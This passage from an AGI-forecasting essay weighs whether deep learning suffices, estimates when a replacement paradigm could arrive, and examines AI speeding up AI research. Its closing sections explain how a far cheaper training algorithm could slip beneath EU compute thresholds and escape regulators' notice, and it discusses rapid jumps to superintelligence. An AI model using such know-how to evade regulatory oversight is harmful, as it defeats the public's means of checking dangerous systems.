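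Deep learning accounts for almost all the compute these systems use. Rubinstein could check the whole Riemann proof on a university's servers, while training a leading model takes a data centre. But a component can be essential without using much compute. For example, Gaussian elimination solves the parity problem in about a million steps, while an ordinary network may never learn to solve it.

It is more useful to ask where the learning happens, because hardware sufficiency and deep-learning sufficiency are claims about learning algorithms. Lean doesn't learn, so everything the system learned from data is in the network's weights, which gradient descent adjusted. If a deep network reached AGI with today's calculators, search engines and proof checkers, it would therefore show that deep learning was enough, with help from tools that take little computing power. If a new component did much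 of the learning by some other method, deep learning and that method would share the credit. Marcus could still be right that networks need symbolic tools, but under this definition that would no longer be an objection to deep-learning sufficiency.

### How earlier predictions have fared

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus mainly argued that scale alone would not produce reliable understanding and that AI would need to combine networks with symbols. By Naam's figures, reliability is still a weakness in real work. Whether AI has needed symbols depends on whether using Lean counts as combining the two. If the title meant that progress was about to stop, it was wrong. Leech and colleagues recall that five years ago every AI system struggled with simple word problems from primary school. But the title is too vague to test, because Marcus didn't say what would stop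 improving or by when.

Two months later he was more specific, listing five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. They included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. 42% of OpenAI's results are already in that form, so the prediction about proofs looks likely to fail, though "any proof" is a demanding standard.

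Yann LeCun said in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because no text explains this. He was clearly wrong, since models could answer such questions within about a year. LeCun could say that they don't really understand the answer, but then he would need another test of understanding. Yudkowsky's guess that GPT would level off around GPT-4 was also wrong, at least for the models that followed.

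Many people with no theory about the limits of deep learning also underestimated it. Mowshowitz reports that as recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that just before Alpöge announced one, they expected it in about 2035. Williams adds that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given only a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven math problems with million-dollar prizes.

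Some optimists have been wrong too, expecting success on tests to carry over to ordinary work sooner than it did. By Naam's calculation, the *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, implied time horizons more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. Sceptics have mostly been wrong about particular tasks they said models would never do.

### Results that separate the two claims

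All these successes support both claims, but the failures count only against the claim about deep learning. If LLMs never learned to design a useful experiment, the brain would still be evidence that some learning algorithm can. Failures of current LLMs are also weak evidence about other deep networks, including ones that keep learning during use.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has less bearing on the dispute between people like Dario Amodei and Steven Byrnes than its fame suggests. Amodei expects skill at checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks. Byrnes can treat superhuman mathematics as a narrow skill, as he does superhuman chess. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Even if he is right, his claim doesn't cover tasks that nobody can definitely test. Williams suggests that models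 may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Byrnes's own test, building a billion-dollar company without human help, requires work of that kind, and no AI system is known to have passed it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he imagines people like current AIs, who could do parts of the work but would need angels to step in repeatedly to give them tasks and keep the project on course. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at the company, where agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

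If METR's trend continued, the time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in less than two years. Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that AI may not need a horizon much longer than that, because people can divide most long projects into parts that take less than a year. But someone has to choose the parts and notice when the plan is wrong. In Byrnes's comparison, that is the angels' job, and results on METR's judgment tasks suggest that models are still poor at it.

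Byrnes's test is also very slow. A company usually takes years to reach $1 billion in revenue, so an AI that could already build one would not yet have had time to prove it. Public models have had time horizons of a full working day for less than a year, so their failure to build such a company so far is only weak evidence that they can't.

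## If deep learning falls short, what could replace it, and how soon?

If existing hardware is enough for AGI but no deep-learning system will ever reach it, when AGI arrives depends on how long it would take to find a replacement. Few people have tried to estimate that, though people often conclude that AGI would be decades away.

### Estimating from the age of the last advance

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander makes an estimate with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. If the last big advance came a years ago, the chance that the next comparable one takes more than another t years is

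a/(a + t)

The rule assumes that we are equally likely to be at any point in the gap between the two advances. This means there is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter, in which case the remaining wait is at most a third of the time already passed. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

| Last comparable advance | Age in years | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
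|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes from the first two rows that even people who think AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer or deep learning should give it a 25% chance of coming within three to five years. People who think LLMs will lead to AGI expect AGI at about that time.

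If deep learning itself is not enough, the first row is too optimistic, because replacing the transformer with another deep network wouldn't help. The second row fits better. The third row applies the same rule to an older advance on Alexander's list, and suits someone who expects AGI not to use layered networks at all. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use some kind of neural network, since the brain is one.

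The estimate depends more on the choice of row than on the arithmetic, and the rule doesn't determine which row to use. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the 2024 models that reason at length before answering. Someone who counted those as the last comparable advance would expect the next within about two years. The next big advance might not be the one AGI needs, or AGI might need several.

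The rule also ignores everything we know about the field. Alexander thinks the rule overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI will soon add to their number. But most of the new researchers work on LLMs, so they may do little to speed up the search for something else.

With Alexander's dates, the rule would have predicted past advances poorly. In 2009, 42 years after multi-layer networks, it would have given a 2% chance of a comparable advance within a year, and deep learning arrived in 2010. In 1977 it would have given even odds of an advance within ten years, but the next one took 33. The rule is a good argument against being confident that a replacement is far off, but weak evidence for any particular date.

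Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to use an algorithm like the brain's, says in *Foom & Doom 1* that AGI is "probably" 5 to 25 years away, but that nobody really knows. He points out that LLMs went from not existing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He doubts that anyone will find the new algorithm in under five years, given researchers' progress so far. The rule suggests a wider range. Because deep learning is 16 years old, the rule gives a 24% chance of an advance in under 5 years, 37% in 5 to 25 years and 39% later than that.

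### Hardware that is already waiting

Developers have now built the data centres, so a better algorithm could use this compute overhang at once, without the wait for hardware that the transformer faced. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander says that developers spent most of that time scaling up.

If Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is right, hardware running at GPT-6 Astra's rough training speed of 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s could do all the computation a brain does in 32 years in about three hours. The same hardware could then run about 90,000 minds at human speed.

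A real learner would take longer than three hours, because some steps must wait for others and some learning requires acting in the world. Byrnes expects training from scratch to adult level to take perhaps a couple of weeks, with many copies learning in parallel. The new algorithm might also run poorly on today's chips, which are optimised for multiplying large blocks of numbers. But even at 1% of the chips' speed, it could complete a lifetime of computation in under two weeks.

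Companies would also have to be willing to use their machines this way, and Alexander doubts they will be while LLMs keep improving. He predicts that if scaling stops working, there will be a few months of confusion while companies try paradigms that people have already proposed, and then progress will resume. That is plausible if one of those proposals is the right one. If nobody has proposed the right algorithm yet, having the hardware ready will shorten the time between its discovery and its full use, but not the search for it.

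### A sudden jump or a gradual blend?

Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything that looks clearly relevant to AGI, it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. The *AI 2027* scenario estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years for LLMs. Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI would take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run in which it first looks relevant to AGI and becomes superintelligent in the same week.

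His main reason is that LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful early, but once they have absorbed what people know, it is unclear how to improve them further. A brain-like learner would have to work out everything for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. Any obstacle that could keep it from becoming superintelligent would probably also have kept it from mastering language and doing useful intellectual work. Researchers would therefore have solved most of the hard problems before anyone noticed the learner, and could then make it larger and faster and run more copies. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

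One long reply to the essay argues for a much smoother transition. Researchers would find a weak version of the new method first, and would probably combine it with LLMs instead of discarding them. Even if the brain uses little imitation, an engineer could add 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation learning to a brain-like system and get useful results sooner. The critic also doubts that a method with a simple core idea would be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years to develop.

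The critic also reads the history of game-playing programs differently from Byrnes. In both chess and Go, programs took many years to progress from ordinary human skill to beating everyone. The critic estimates that a system like AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play. That step is small but not negligible for a company with spare data centres, and the critic expects slower gains in other fields.

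The compute overhang supports parts of both views. If the first working replacement for deep learning is a thousand times less efficient than the brain, it would need about 10²⁷ FLOP to learn as much as a person does in 32 years. OpenAI is estimated to have used roughly that much for GPT-6 Astra. A large company could therefore train the replacement long before anyone knew how to do so on a gaming card, and people would see an expensive, imperfect version first. The critic expects that version to appear more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on such a card.

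But a company will spend that much on an unproven method only if small experiments look promising, and Byrnes expects them to look unimpressive until nearly the end. If he is right about that, researchers might make the method efficient before anyone tries it at scale, and the overhang would then make the jump larger.

### LLMs that find their own replacement

LLMs could also lead to AGI indirectly, by discovering the algorithm for it without becoming AGI themselves. Deep-learning sufficiency would then be false, because the AGI itself would not be a deep learning system, but progress in deep learning would still determine when AGI arrived.

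Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting online, put this possibility to Byrnes in a discussion. He could find no argument that made him confident an LLM trained with 10²⁹ FLOP couldn't do it. Such a system might be clumsy and unsuitable for many purposes, but still good enough to develop a better design within another year or two. It could, for instance, solve problems through long searches, turn the solutions into training data and train a successor that needed less searching. This would take far more time and compute than an algorithm that learned from experience, but developers might have enough of both. Nesov claimed only that nobody could know whether this would work before trying it. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach 10²⁹ FLOP a little less than three years after GPT-6 Astra.

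Byrnes answered that he also expected LLMs to fall short, though he wasn't sure, and that he wanted to discuss the case in which people invent the new algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he expects LLMs to help the inventors the way search engines and programming libraries do, but not to become researchers in their own right. He adds that he isn't sure he cares even if LLMs do find the algorithm, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards. That is reasonable for someone working on the safety of brain-like AGI, but if LLMs can do the research, his estimate of 5 to 25 years could be much too long.

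### How good is AI at AI research?

The most direct evidence is about designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model or person being tested decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

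Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multipliers have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So models are rapidly getting faster at matching experts, but their progress beyond expert level is slower.

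Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the AI-designed submissions. They had another model label 540 of them by originality, and none contained a major component that wasn't already in the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts' submissions didn't contain one either, so this isn't strong evidence against the indirect route. Doing well on a 40-hour problem doesn't require inventing a new learning algorithm, so we can't tell from this test whether a model could invent one.

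Other results are more worrying for the indirect route. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so models had to build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few problems the drop could be chance. The best human experts first measured how much their results varied by luck and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. One leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Someone looking for the brain's algorithm would have no ready-made score and would face many small, ambiguous improvements, so these weaknesses would matter more than they do on the benchmark.

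TasteVal also gives the model its problem, but choosing a problem may be the hardest part of finding a new paradigm. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that choice in *IdeaTaste*. They had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' work in broad direction but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. However, the benchmark gives higher scores to proposals that resemble what researchers went on to do, so a brilliant proposal for an algorithm that everyone else had overlooked would get a low score.

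### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Forecasts of the indirect route depend heavily on whether AI has begun to speed up research inside companies. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

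Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

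METR is uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3x to 3x. Its estimate also measures the pace of all AI progress at a company that mainly improves LLMs. A company that improves LLMs twice as fast won't necessarily find an alternative to them twice as fast. If LLMs have a ceiling, AI researchers could bring the field to it sooner and then get stuck there.

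But a superhuman AI researcher would still change the search for an alternative. A company could run many copies and have some of them work on ideas its human staff had no time for. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If that AI is a deep network, deep learning will have reached AGI without a replacement.

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated. On 29 November, the company's head of AI development, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind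 Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this meant AI helping researchers design models, adjust settings, produce training data and find bugs.

The two statements could both be true. The report assessed one model in October, while Kavukcuoglu was describing a series of four that ended in mid-November. AI can also speed up many parts of a project without speeding up the whole much, if people or computing power still limit the pace. Still, "major factor" and "no significant acceleration" are hard to reconcile completely, and neither statement comes with a measurement that would let outsiders choose between them. Both are also about developing better Gemini models, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could invent something to replace those models.

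### What a cheaper algorithm would do to compute thresholds

Many AI rules use training compute as a sign of how dangerous a model might be. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers and report serious incidents. Using compute as a sign of danger works as long as the most capable models take the most compute, which has been roughly true of deep learning.

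GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is 94 times the threshold. If someone found an algorithm that needed a thousandth as much compute, an equally capable system would take less than a tenth of the threshold.

Byrnes's guess for AGI itself, a thousandth of the compute used for LLMs in 2022, is lower still. With GPT-4, his own example, it works out like this:

- 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/500 of the threshold
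- Ten H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each: 2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days
- 5,600 chip-hours at $2.50 an hour: about $14,000

In practice, chips rarely reach their full speed, so the bill might be two or three times as high. A small company or a university department could still afford it. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known. He therefore considers it only slightly helpful for governments to know where the large data centres are and what they are running.

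Legislators could lower the threshold, but a limit of 2 × 10²² FLOP would also have covered GPT-3 and AlphaStar. Regulators would have to examine a huge number of harmless models to find the dangerous one. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. That helps only if the Commission finds out about the model in time, and Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to attract few users before it becomes superintelligent.

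Compute thresholds would work better if the new method improved gradually. A first version that was a thousand times less efficient than the brain would need about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the EU's limit, so regulators would hear about it and have some time to change the rules before the method needed much less compute. Large companies would probably keep using all the compute they had, so their strongest models would stay above the threshold whatever the algorithm. The rules would mainly miss smaller developers who reached the same abilities later.

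A cap on the size of training runs could even make a later jump larger, if it left the chips in place. Companies would have more reason to look for methods that need less compute, and whoever found one could use the hardware the cap had left idle. Governments could restrict the research instead, but Byrnes thinks they are so unlikely to regulate small experiments and published papers that the option isn't worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs may help the people trying to replace them, who can present their work as the safer alternative.
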